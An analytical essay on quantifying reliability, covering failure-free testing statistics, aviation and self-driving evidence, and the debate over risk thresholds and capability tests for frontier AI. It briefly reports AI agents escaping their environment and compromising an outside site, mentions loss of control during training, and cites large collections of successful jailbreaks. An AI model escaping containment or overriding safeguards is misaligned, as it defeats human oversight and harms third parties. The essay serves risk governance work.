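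A good development process is weaker evidence of reliability than one might hope. If a method has produced ten ultra-reliable products in ten attempts, similar reasoning gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next will fall short. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining several kinds of evidence supports somewhat stronger claims, but not claims of failure rates several powers of ten lower.

They did not consider 10⁻⁹ an unreasonable requirement, since a large fleet flies for decades and each aircraft has many critical systems. They advised against designs that require complex software to be this reliable. Under British nuclear guidance at the time, designers had to assume that safety software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, and get any further protection from separate safety systems.

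### 275 million miles and the fleets since

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If they were 20% safer, a test with an 80% chance of showing it would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same fleet. Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. If no injuries occurred, 3.9 million miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

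*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the RAND calculation, like similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, uses a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The error can be large for very safe cars. For a car 80% safer than human drivers, the RAND formula gives 177 million miles, less than RAND's own minimum for a car that never kills anyone. An exact Poisson calculation gives about 580 million.

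When they wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had passed 271 million driverless miles by mid-2026. At 25 mph, this is about 11 million hours, enough to show a rate below 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for any kind of failure that never happened in those miles. Demonstrating the EU's example figure of one death per 10 million hours would take 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death. Demonstrating aviation's 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 75 billion miles without a failure.

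Driving by large fleets therefore makes it feasible to measure death rates directly if they are close to the human rate. But most of this evidence comes from cars that were already carrying passengers, so it came too late to inform the original decision to release them.

### Updates and new conditions

The rule of three assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test, but developers keep changing their software. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair may introduce a new fault worse than the old one. They see no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

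A cautious assessor would restart the count of failure-free hours after every software change. Suppose a fleet has driven 10 million hours, split equally among 20 software versions, without a particular type of failure. The whole record supports an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, while the latest version's 500,000 hours support only a weaker limit of 6 × 10⁻⁶.

Retraining is harder to assess than an ordinary repair. A programmer who edits one function can often show that the edit doesn't affect the rest of the program. Retraining can alter parameters that the model uses for every input, so a detector that gets better at spotting cyclists may start to miss pedestrians it used to detect. Rerunning the old tests checks only the scenes in the test set. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, call it problematic to add up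 miles across software upgrades, and point out that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdraws it.

Restarting the record from zero after a small change is too strict, because the old record is still evidence about the developer's methods. How much weight it should get depends on the chance that the update made failures more likely, which somebody has to estimate.

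New conditions weaken the evidence even if the software stays the same. If 1% of the fleet's 10 million hours were in snow, those 100,000 hours support a limit of only 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour in snow. If the company then moves to a city where a third of driving is in snow, it can claim an overall limit of about 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 30 times higher than before the move.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

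The rule of three does not use what engineers knew before the test. Bayesian methods can include that knowledge, but they normally require a full probability distribution over possible failure rates, which few engineers could defend. In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only one or two beliefs, and the calculation uses the least favourable distribution that fits them.

Suppose the target is 10⁻⁷ failures per hour and engineers are 90% confident, before the test, that the true rate is 10⁻⁸ or lower. The least favourable distribution puts the whole 90% at exactly 10⁻⁸. It puts the other 10% just above 10⁻⁷, because a system that barely misses the target is the hardest bad system to detect. After T hours without a failure, their confidence that the system meets the target is at least

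0.9e^(−T/10⁸) ÷ (0.9e^(−T/10⁸) + 0.1e^(−T/10⁷))

This approach reaches 95% confidence after 8.3 million hours, compared with 30 million under the rule of three. The size of the reduction depends on how confident the engineers were at the start.

| Confidence before the test | Clean hours needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million |
| 80% | 17 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |
| 94% | 2.1 million |
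| 95% | none |

The method uses cautious assumptions wherever the engineers state no belief, but it takes their stated belief as given. If the evidence justified only 50% confidence at the start instead of 90%, the same 8.3 million hours would raise confidence to 68%. The calculation also assumes that the system doesn't change and that the test hours resemble future use.

The starting belief therefore needs evidence of its own. Dong and colleagues suggest that, for a vehicle containing a classifier, this evidence could come from their estimates of the classifier's error rate, weighted by how often it will meet different inputs. That would connect tests of the component with road tests of the whole system, although any mistake in the estimate for the classifier would carry over to the estimate for the vehicle.

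### Testing channels separately

Developers can also test each channel of a redundant system separately and multiply their failure rates. The illustrative car from the allocation example is allowed to miss one pedestrian in 5 million conflicts. Demonstrating that rate by testing the whole system would take 15 million conflicts without a miss. If the car's two channels fail independently, each is allowed to miss one pedestrian in 2,200, which would take about 6,700 conflicts per channel without a miss to demonstrate.

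This assumes independence, which the smaller tests can't confirm. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A tester could run them for a century and probably see no joint failure. If the tester then assumed independence, the calculated failure rate would be more than 300 times too low.

An experiment by Knight and Leveson gives evidence against the assumption that versions of a program fail independently. Programmers separately wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than expected if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

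### Near misses and staged release

Near misses and minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. For human drivers, there are about 70 reported injuries for every death. If the ratio were the same for automated cars, a few million miles of injury data would be enough to estimate their death rate.

The ratio of deaths to injuries may well be different from that of human drivers. A car that caused a tenth as many injuries as human drivers, but one death for every seven injuries, would kill as many people as they do. Koopman and Widen doubt that forecasts based on minor crashes will be accurate, because such forecasts depend on failures being random and independent. But a power cut that disables traffic lights could affect hundreds of cars with the same software at once.

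Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, accept that nobody can prove a car's safety before release. They propose limiting the number of cars sold at first, while the manufacturer monitors accidents and near misses and corrects the faults it finds. On German motorways, they would initially tolerate about 23 more fatal accidents a year, which is roughly the normal yearly variation. Automated cars would have to be clearly safer than the trend for conventional driving once they had replaced all other cars.

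According to Airbus figures, each new generation of airliners had a higher fatal accident rate than existing aircraft when it entered service, but the lowest rate of all after five to ten years.

Staged release assumes that failures are detected quickly and that the harm grows with the size of the fleet. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, a small first stage offers much less protection. Staged release can also be very slow. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a manufacturer with 100,000 failure-free hours and no other evidence has a 50% chance of a failure in the next 100,000. To keep that chance to 10%, it would have to limit the next stage to about 11,000 hours. A manufacturer that expands faster is relying on a prior belief that its cars are safe.

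### Downer on how aviation became safe

*Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2023), a book about technologies that must not fail, argues that tests and models could never have established the reliability of airliners, even though airliners seem to be the best evidence that engineers can predict very low failure rates. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) sets out the argument in detail.

Regulators can't test a system for a billion hours, so they test its parts and combine the results in a model. Every test requires judgements about how well it represents real use. For example, engineers check that an engine can survive a bird strike by firing freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, but they still disagree about the right kind, number and speed of birds. Small doubts like these hardly matter for most products, but even a small error could invalidate a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

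Yet airliners are about as reliable as the calculations predict. Downer argues that this is because regulators rely in practice on the record of earlier aircraft. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so they can learn a good deal about the next model from decades of flights. They adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades.

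Aircraft engineers also learn from crashes. After two Comet airliners were lost in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that the corners of the rectangular windows had caused cracks that pressure tests had not revealed. Airliners have had rounded windows since.

Downer treats Concorde as a test of this explanation because its design was so new. Concorde had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, a much worse rate than that of conventional airliners. But a single crash is weak evidence, since the 95% interval for the crash rate runs from 1 in 9,000 flights to 1 in 2 million. Vincent's figure for ordinary aircraft in the 1970s, about four severe accidents per million hours, falls within that range if a flight lasts two hours. The broader history, including the Airbus figures on new generations, supports Downer better than Concorde does.

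If Downer is right, aviation's success is little reason to trust a calculated failure rate for a new technology. Driverless taxi fleets have some of aviation's advantages, since they run many similar vehicles and record failures in detail. But a company that frequently retrains its models loses much of the design stability that makes past records useful.

### The case for keeping the numbers

Defenders of quantified assessment agree with much of this. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still hold that there are limits to what anyone can credibly claim about a system before it enters service. They see one benefit of probability as its ability to show how little reason there is for confidence.

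On this view, Downer's account describes a kind of statistical evidence. A regulator who expects a new airliner to be as safe as the last one assumes that the two are similar enough, and that assumption could be wrong. The doubt exists whether or not the regulator puts a number on it, but a probability makes it explicit and easier for other people to examine.

The usual alternative is to require careful development, as aviation's software standard does. Littlewood and Strigini say that the standard requires a very low failure probability but accepts evidence that can't establish one. One consequence was that the British aviation authority certified the Airbus A320, an early airliner with computerised flight controls, without being able to fully verify the aircraft's software. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, a senior regulator there, admitting that the authority could not do so.

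Littlewood and Strigini also object that there is no agreement on what failure rate results from using the methods IEC 61508 recommends. Without some estimate of the results, engineers can't settle which methods work better. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) adds that estimates help show that risk is ALARP. Ashmore finds that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

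Other engineers accept probability but would drop claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate, as Ladkin (2005) recommends. Littlewood and Strigini set no fixed limit on how low a failure rate engineers can demonstrate, because that depends on the system and the evidence. For example, faster computers now allow far more simulated testing than in 1993, but engineers have to ask whether the simulator is accurate and whether it can recognise a wrong answer.

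Both positions favour designs that require less reliability from any single part. The runway-sign detector is allowed to miss one sign in 5,000 because pilots are also watching. A developer could check that rate with about 15,000 encounters and no misses. The freight train has no driver as a backup, so its developers would need 30 million hours of failure-free operation or a convincing argument that its channels don't fail together.

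## The case for deriving frontier AI thresholds from risk targets

A frontier AI model has no predecessors with decades of service, as a new airliner does, and is not limited to a single task, as a runway-sign detector is. Some researchers would still start with a limit on harm, as aviation and nuclear regulators do, and derive from it the abilities a model may have and the safeguards it needs. They accept that the numbers would be rough, but they argue that developers already decide how much risk to accept each time they release a model, without stating a limit that anyone else could examine.

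### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, compares three kinds of threshold. One is a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act classes models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk and gives their developers extra duties. A US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, used 10²⁶. Developers can forecast compute before training starts, but it predicts harm poorly. The paper recommends using compute thresholds only to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

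A capability threshold, such as being able to give a novice working instructions for a biological weapon, is more closely tied to harm than a compute threshold, and developers can test for it. But harm also depends on how many people want such a weapon, whether they can access the model and how well society has prepared.

A risk threshold limits the harm itself, for instance by capping how much a release may raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. It is the hardest of the three to check.

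A risk threshold needs both a severity and a probability, but some laws set only the severity. California's SB 53, for example, covers risks that could contribute to events with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but doesn't say which methods qualify.

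### A decision that developers already make

A company that releases a model accepts some chance that someone will use it to cause serious harm. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers set their risk tolerance implicitly, through the safeguards they choose, and that most outsiders can't tell what it is. The paper defines risk tolerance as a level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, often because their documents use words such as "severe" without giving them a measurable meaning. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, sees a similar benefit in sorting risks into tiers, because defining an "unacceptable" tier forces people to decide how much risk they will accept.

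*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives five arguments for stating the limit openly. One is that a risk threshold concerns harm to society, so it can't restrict a harmless ability the way a badly chosen capability threshold can.

Another argument for deriving thresholds from risk targets is consistency. Suppose a developer's threshold for hacking ability allows ten expected deaths a year, and its threshold for biological knowledge allows 0.1. The developer could probably save lives by moving some of its safety staff to work on hacking risks, but nobody would notice the imbalance unless both risks were measured in the same unit. The paper concedes that risk estimates alone would reveal it, even without a set limit.

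Another argument for a limit is that it ties each risk estimate to a decision, so the company can't calculate a risk and then ignore it. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder to justify a risk after the fact, as it does in older industries. A company that has spent heavily on a model would have to meet the limit or openly change it.

Finally, a risk threshold lets developers limit risk in any way that works, whereas a rule requiring a particular filter could soon be out of date. But a regulator must then check each company's risk estimate, which takes much more expertise than checking for a filter.

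### From a limit on cyberattacks to a benchmark score

A simple example shows how the derivation would work. Suppose a society accepts one extra major cyberattack per 100 years as the price of a new model, and attackers attempt 100 such attacks a year. The number of extra successes a year is the number of attempts multiplied by the increase in each attempt's chance of success, so

100 × increase ≤ 0.01, and therefore increase ≤ 10⁻⁴

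The model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the chance that each attack succeeds. If attackers make 10 attempts a year, the limit is 1 in 1,000, and if they make 1,000, it is 1 in 100,000. Governments can narrow this range better than companies can because they have intelligence about attackers.

The formula assumes that the model doesn't affect the number of attempts. If 1% of attacks succeed without the model, one more attempt a year adds 0.01 successes and uses up the whole limit. A model that attracts new attackers could therefore exceed the limit without making any attack more likely to succeed.

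Nobody could measure an increase of 10⁻⁴ directly. To detect a rise from 1% to 1.01%, a trial with conventional error rates would need about 16 million simulated attacks with the model and as many without it. Measuring one step of the attack is easier. If an attack has five steps, each with an independent 40% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 1% of the time. The limit then allows one step to rise from 40% to 40.4%, which a trial could detect with about 240,000 attempts in each group.

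This is still impractical, but much smaller trials can identify models that are far over the limit. For example, a model that raised one step from 40% to 50% would exceed the limit by a factor of about 26, and a trial with about 400 attempts in each group would probably detect the increase.

Campos and colleagues turn the limit into a rule for everyday use by pairing two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, shows how dangerous the model could be. A key control indicator shows how well safeguards work. Once the tolerance and the model's ability are known, a risk model gives the minimum level of safeguards. In their fictional example, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, must protect it to a specified security level, which keeps the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If the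 developer can't reach that level, it has to halt development.

The table applies this idea to the cyberattack example. The second column contains invented expert estimates, and the last three give the share of the added risk that safeguards must remove.

| Hacking tasks solved | Added chance of success without safeguards | 10 attempts a year | 100 attempts a year | 1,000 attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
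| 40% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | none | none | 50% |
| 60% | 10⁻⁴ | none | none | 90% |
| 80% | 10⁻³ | none | 90% | 99% |

A developer that assumed 10 attempts a year could release the strongest model without safeguards. If the true number were 1,000, even the weakest model would need them. The capability threshold therefore depends as much on facts about attackers as on the model's score.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends building in a margin of safety, which could let developers avoid choosing a single column. Here, they would use the limit for 1,000 attempts until somebody could rule that number out. If the true number were 10, the limit would be a hundred times stricter than necessary. That may be justified to avoid irreversible harm, but it is harder to justify for losses that insurance can cover.

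### Risk models

The second column of the table is the hardest to fill. Jackson and colleagues compare two ways of estimating such figures and draw on a workshop with 22 experts. Several members of the team helped develop the methods, so they aren't neutral judges, but they are frank about the gaps.

One approach comes from SaferAI, a research organisation where Campos, Papadatos and most of their co-authors worked. Analysts choose representative scenarios by attacker, target and method. For each one, they estimate how often an attack begins, how likely it is to succeed and how much damage it does, using historical data for the baseline without AI. Experts then judge how a model with a given benchmark score would change each estimate. A computer draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for yearly damage.

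SaferAI's cyber models include four ways AI might increase harm: more attackers, more attacks per attacker, a better chance of success at each step and more damage per attack. SaferAI found added risk across the types of attack it modelled. The main cause was better skills in some scenarios, and faster work or the arrival of less skilled attackers in others. The simple formula above covers only the chance of success, so it would understate the risk wherever the other factors matter.

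The other approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which. It can represent defences as well as attacks, and analysts can update the result when new evidence arrives. But large networks require many estimates. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no influences requires a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. Standard networks also can't represent feedback, such as attackers changing their methods after defenders respond to them.

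Wisakanto and colleagues adapted nuclear-style risk assessment to AI. Assessors work through a list of a system's abilities, knowledge and means of action, and trace how each could lead to harm. Because no failure history exists, they then assign the risk to a band instead of estimating a single probability. This method helps them find dangers that nobody had thought to model, but they can't tell from a band that spans a factor of ten whether a model is slightly over a limit.

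According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume that their estimates are independent, although this is rarely justified. In the five-step attack, if the same skilled groups succeed at every step and everyone else fails at the first, the chance of success is 40%, not the 1% calculated by assuming independence.

The baseline may also become harder to measure. As attackers adopt AI for routine work, fewer attacks will show what people can do without it. Researchers may then have to recruit participants and compare those who have a model with those who don't. Even people who doubt that risk thresholds are usable yet therefore have a reason to collect baseline data soon.

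### Choosing the acceptable level

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes three ways to set a risk threshold: infer it from the risks people already take, copy it from another industry, or weigh costs against benefits. The first two have weaknesses known from older industries. According to the paper, AI may need the third because its benefits may be unlike those of any other technology.

International shipping offers a precedent. Its regulators used aviation's revenue to measure aviation's benefit to society, calculated the revenue per death, and applied that ratio to ships. If the ratio were one death per $1 billion, an AI industry with $50 billion in annual revenue would be allowed to cause up to 50 deaths a year. One problem with using this method for AI is that revenue may leave out much of the benefit, such as scientific discoveries that anyone can use.

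A cost-benefit calculation with no upper limit on risk could allow many deaths, as British figures show. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the House of Commons by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, uses OECD estimates to put the gain from AI at up to £38 billion in extra output each year, and up to £400 billion after ten years. At HSE's value of £2,264,000 per death, £38 billion would balance about 16,800 deaths. Spread over 69 million people, that is a yearly risk of about 1 in 4,100, more than twice HSE's limit for the public. The gain after ten years would balance a risk of 1 in 390. Few people would accept such a risk for higher output, so there is good reason to combine cost-benefit analysis with a fixed ceiling, as HSE does.

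A limit also needs to specify the period, places and effects it covers. A 12-month period fits a company's business cycle but could exclude a biological weapon that takes three years to build. A limit that covers only one country would miss cyberattacks elsewhere. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests counting only direct effects, which would include harm by malicious users but exclude job losses.

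Raman and colleagues define intolerable risk more broadly, including severe harm to human rights, greater inequality and unwelcome changes in social norms, as well as deaths and economic loss. They worry that a focus on catastrophic misuse distracts from harms that models already cause. But it is hard to see what number would limit a decline in democratic norms. Campos and colleagues suggest describing a harmful scenario in words and limiting only its probability. One of their examples allows up to a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That is about once a decade, ten times the rate allowed by the cyberattack limit above.

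Most supporters of risk thresholds want governments to make these choices. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* finds that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. The Commons committee says that such decisions must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament. The first of the ten gaps it identifies in British AI safety rules is that they do not define acceptable harm or risk thresholds. Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues propose that companies consult the public, publish their own risk tolerance and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

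### Limits on the risk of extinction

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed limiting the annual risk of human extinction from AI to between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. With 8 billion people alive, the looser limit amounts to 80 expected deaths a year, and each person's risk would be a hundredth of the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable.

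Russell's figure therefore looks strict beside limits on individual risk but lenient beside limits on accidents with many deaths. Extending FERC's line for dams to 8 billion deaths would give a limit of 1 in 8 trillion a year, although that would stretch the line far beyond its purpose. Neither comparison counts the future generations who would never be born. Other industries' limits can therefore support very different limits on extinction, and the choice among them is largely ethical.

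An older figure comes from the atomic bomb project, where physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. By the novelist Pearl Buck's account of a 1959 interview, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, denied that there had ever been such a probability and said the reaction was impossible. If Bethe was right, the story is a poor precedent for comparing a calculated risk with a limit. A limit of three in a million for a single test would allow as much risk as 300 years at Russell's looser figure.

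Limits this low may be useful even when risk estimates are poor, because precision matters only near the limit. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimate of catastrophic risk was 5 to 10%. A 5% risk spread over a century would be about 5 in 10,000 a year, or 50,000 times Russell's looser limit. Even if the researchers overestimated the risk a thousandfold, it would still be 50 times the limit. These estimates are opinions rather than measurements, and they describe the risk people expect, not the risk they would accept. But anyone who adopts Russell's limit needs a strong argument that the researchers are wrong by a factor of tens of thousands before concluding that AI meets it.

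### Sharing a limit among developers

If every developer may use the whole limit, the total risk grows with the number of developers. Suppose a government caps the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe at 10⁻⁴, and five companies each release four models a year. If the risks add up and the shares are equal, each release may contribute

10⁻⁴ ÷ (5 × 4) = 5 × 10⁻⁶

With ten companies and monthly releases, the share falls to about 8 × 10⁻⁷. If each of the original five companies had a cap of 10⁻⁴ instead, the total could reach 5 × 10⁻⁴.

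Equal shares per release would reward companies for splitting one large update into several small ones. They would also miss dangers that arise before release. Campos and colleagues point out that a model could escape its developer's control during training, so a complete budget has to include training and internal use. The risks from different models also may not be additive. An attacker who can choose among five similar models needs only one, so the fifth may add little to the danger from misuse. Accidents and loss of control are different, because each company's model could cause its own.

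A company also has to divide its share. Campos and colleagues describe the tolerance as a budget that a developer can divide among different abilities. A company that wants a better programming model might allot more to cyberattacks and accept stricter limits on biological knowledge. This is like dividing a car's limit among its hazards, except that the developer expects to benefit from the more dangerous ability.

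Banerjee and Raju divide the limit by technical component instead. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe a system that watches an AI in use and limits its data, computing resources or models when the estimated risk is too high. The total budget is the sum of three parts:

B = B(data) + B(hardware) + B(model)

The risk from each component must stay within its own budget. Suppose three components have budgets of 3, 1 and 6 and estimated risks of 2, 1 and 7. The total risk equals the total budget of 10, but the third component, the model, exceeds its own budget, so the system has to intervene.

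They take the budgets as given and say that the split doesn't imply that the three parts cause harm independently. This limits the split's use for setting thresholds. Engineers can estimate the failure rates of a car's brakes and camera separately. But a language model's dangerous ability comes from its data, training method and computing power together, so there may be no fact about how much of the risk each contributes. The split could still help an operator decide where to intervene first.

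Government caps on whole companies avoid this problem. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes American rules for slowing the most advanced AI development. In its worked example, as Gan describes it, outside assessors estimate the risk from each of three companies and the government caps it. The chance of catastrophe while AI advances from automating programming to surpassing human experts falls from 75% to about 40%. If the three companies contribute equally, each still has about a 16% chance of causing the catastrophe. The figures are judgements for a scenario, but they show how far even supporters of government caps may be from aviation's standards.

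Gan uses this scenario in an economic model to explain why a cap would have to apply to every company. Each company chooses how much computing power to spend on making its models more capable. The first to succeed is more likely to win a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all the companies. Each company therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed while bearing only a third of the danger it adds.

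| | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows down, the others respond | 0.06% and 35% | 57% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

A company that slows down alone achieves only 27% of the reduction a common rule would bring. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, wouldn't slow the race in this model. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on the pace of development.

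The results depend heavily on the 75% starting figure. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4%, so cooperation gains much less. The common rule maximises the companies' joint value and leaves out customers and everybody else, so it isn't a risk target that a society would choose. Its 6% risk, spread over the 69 months of development, is about 1% a year, or a million times Russell's looser limit. Even companies that cooperated perfectly in their own interest could therefore impose far more risk than the public would accept, which supports the view that governments should choose the limit.

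### Informing decisions without determining them

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* doesn't recommend letting a risk estimate alone decide whether a company releases a model. Its main reason is that the estimates are unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, the worst events are rare, and nobody fully understands why models fail. Raman and colleagues likewise warn that estimates for novel catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line.

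A risk threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. An assessor who lowers the probability of each of five steps by a fifth reduces the final figure by two thirds, and no single change would look suspicious. The paper suggests giving each step to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one might estimate the chance that a group obtains the material and another the chance that it releases the weapon. This makes it harder for one person to bias the final figure, but it doesn't help if the company chooses assessors who are all optimistic, so regulators may need to make their own estimates.

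Critics add that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has more uses than its maker can foresee or answer for. The paper acknowledges this and argues that it is a reason to specify which harms count. It argues that the case for limits is strongest where a single event could cause great harm and no other company stands between the developer and the user. It also acknowledges that people will disagree about the value of a life or of future generations. Companies already make these judgements whenever they release a model, so the disagreement is a reason to begin the public discussion early.

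The paper therefore recommends using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which companies can test more reliably. A company would estimate the capability level at which risk becomes unacceptable, then base everyday decisions on whether a model has reached it. It could also estimate the risk of a particular release directly, in case the capability threshold is in the wrong place. In both uses, the risk estimate would be one consideration among several.

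This compromise weakens the argument about commitment. The paper would let a company keep a capability threshold even when its own estimate suggests the risk is too high, if the capability is very useful or the company has good reasons to distrust the estimate. A company under commercial pressure can nearly always find such reasons.

A better option, which the paper also mentions, is to give the limit a fixed consequence less drastic than a ban. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company would have to notify its regulator or commission further outside tests, and the regulator might have the power to veto the release. An unreliable estimate could then cause delay and expense but could not by itself stop a useful model. The company also could not dismiss the estimate on its own.

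## The case for capability thresholds and comparisons instead

Some experts think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to have even this limited role. They want companies to base decisions on things they can test or compare. A company doesn't need to estimate the chance of a pandemic to check whether a model gives correct instructions for making a pathogen. It can also ask whether the model is more dangerous than those already on the market.

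At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute held a discussion between AI developers and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. Participants pointed out how hard it would be to set limits like aviation's for models that are new, keep changing and have many uses. The OECD's account of the discussion has the same main title, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, as the paper by Koessler and colleagues.

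The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents several leading developers, makes a similar case in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It calls capability thresholds a compromise between compute and risk thresholds. It accepts that risk thresholds would be a more direct basis for decisions if reliable estimates existed, so its main objection is that they are premature.

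### Little data and deliberate misuse

Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened by combining the recorded failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. AI developers have no such records, so their estimates rely mostly on expert judgement, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains. Three years without an AI-enabled catastrophe don't help much either, because by the rule of three they rule out only rates above one a year.

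Some participants at the summit replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. This only partly answers the objection, because a language model has no equivalent of a pump whose failure rate is already known from other plants.

Smaller incidents could supply some of the missing data. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment in August 2026 and compromised Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. If escapes like this became common, analysts could estimate their frequency directly, but they would still have to guess how many would end in disaster.

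Deliberate misuse causes a different problem, because a learned component's failure rate depends on its inputs and attackers choose those inputs. Suppose a safeguard fails on 1 in 10,000 phrasings of a dangerous request. A person who asks once will almost certainly get a refusal, but an attacker who tries 10,000 random phrasings has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then post it online. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

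Supporters of risk targets can reply that analysts already model attackers, as SaferAI does for cybercrime. Capability thresholds also rely on assumptions about attackers. A company that decides a certain level of hacking skill is too dangerous has assumed something about how many people would misuse it.

### Open-ended use, identical copies and unlimited harm

Engineers can list the hazards of a runway-sign detector, but nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model. The same knowledge of biology might help one user develop a drug and another a weapon. A risk target can still cover a few specified harms, such as deaths from biological attacks, however they come about. Capability thresholds also depend on a list of dangers, which may be incomplete. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's December 2025 assessment, found that none of twelve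 companies had committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk.

Another difficulty is that copies of a model share its faults. Suppose a million copies of an AI agent run for a year, and each has a one in a million chance of a serious failure. If the failures are independent, about one copy will fail. If a single trigger affects every copy, there will probably be no failures, but there is a one in a million chance that all the copies fail together. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, so a limit on the average treats them the same. The limits on an F-N chart treat them differently, because they are set separately for small and large accidents. This difficulty is therefore an objection to limits on average harm, but not to risk targets in general.

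It is harder to answer the objection that the harm may have no clear upper limit. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Event | Yearly probability | Deaths | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accident | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Major attack | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 100 |
| Human extinction | 1 in a million | 8 billion | 8,000 |

Almost 99% of the expected deaths come from extinction, the event that analysts know least about. The total would fall to about 900 if the true probability of extinction were ten times lower, and rise to about 80,000 if it were ten times higher. A regulator could set a separate limit for each row so that the extinction estimate didn't outweigh the others, but nobody could check that estimate against accident records.

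These obstacles are much greater for some risks than for others. Participants at the summit warned against applying one standard to every kind of risk, because cybercrime is well established while the dangers of autonomous AI are new. Regulators could reasonably use risk targets for cyberattacks, where there is some data on losses, long before they could use them for loss of control.

### What capability tests can settle

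Capability tests are most informative when a model fails them. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues suggest in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) that evaluators start with cheap, easy tests and move to harder ones only if necessary. Several of them work at the European AI Office but write in a personal capacity.

One example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in software. One test, HonestCyberEval, shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that clearly fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed against real software, so evaluators don't need to estimate the number of criminals. If the model succeeds, they can use BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work, or CyberGym, which covers more flaws but appears to cost the most.

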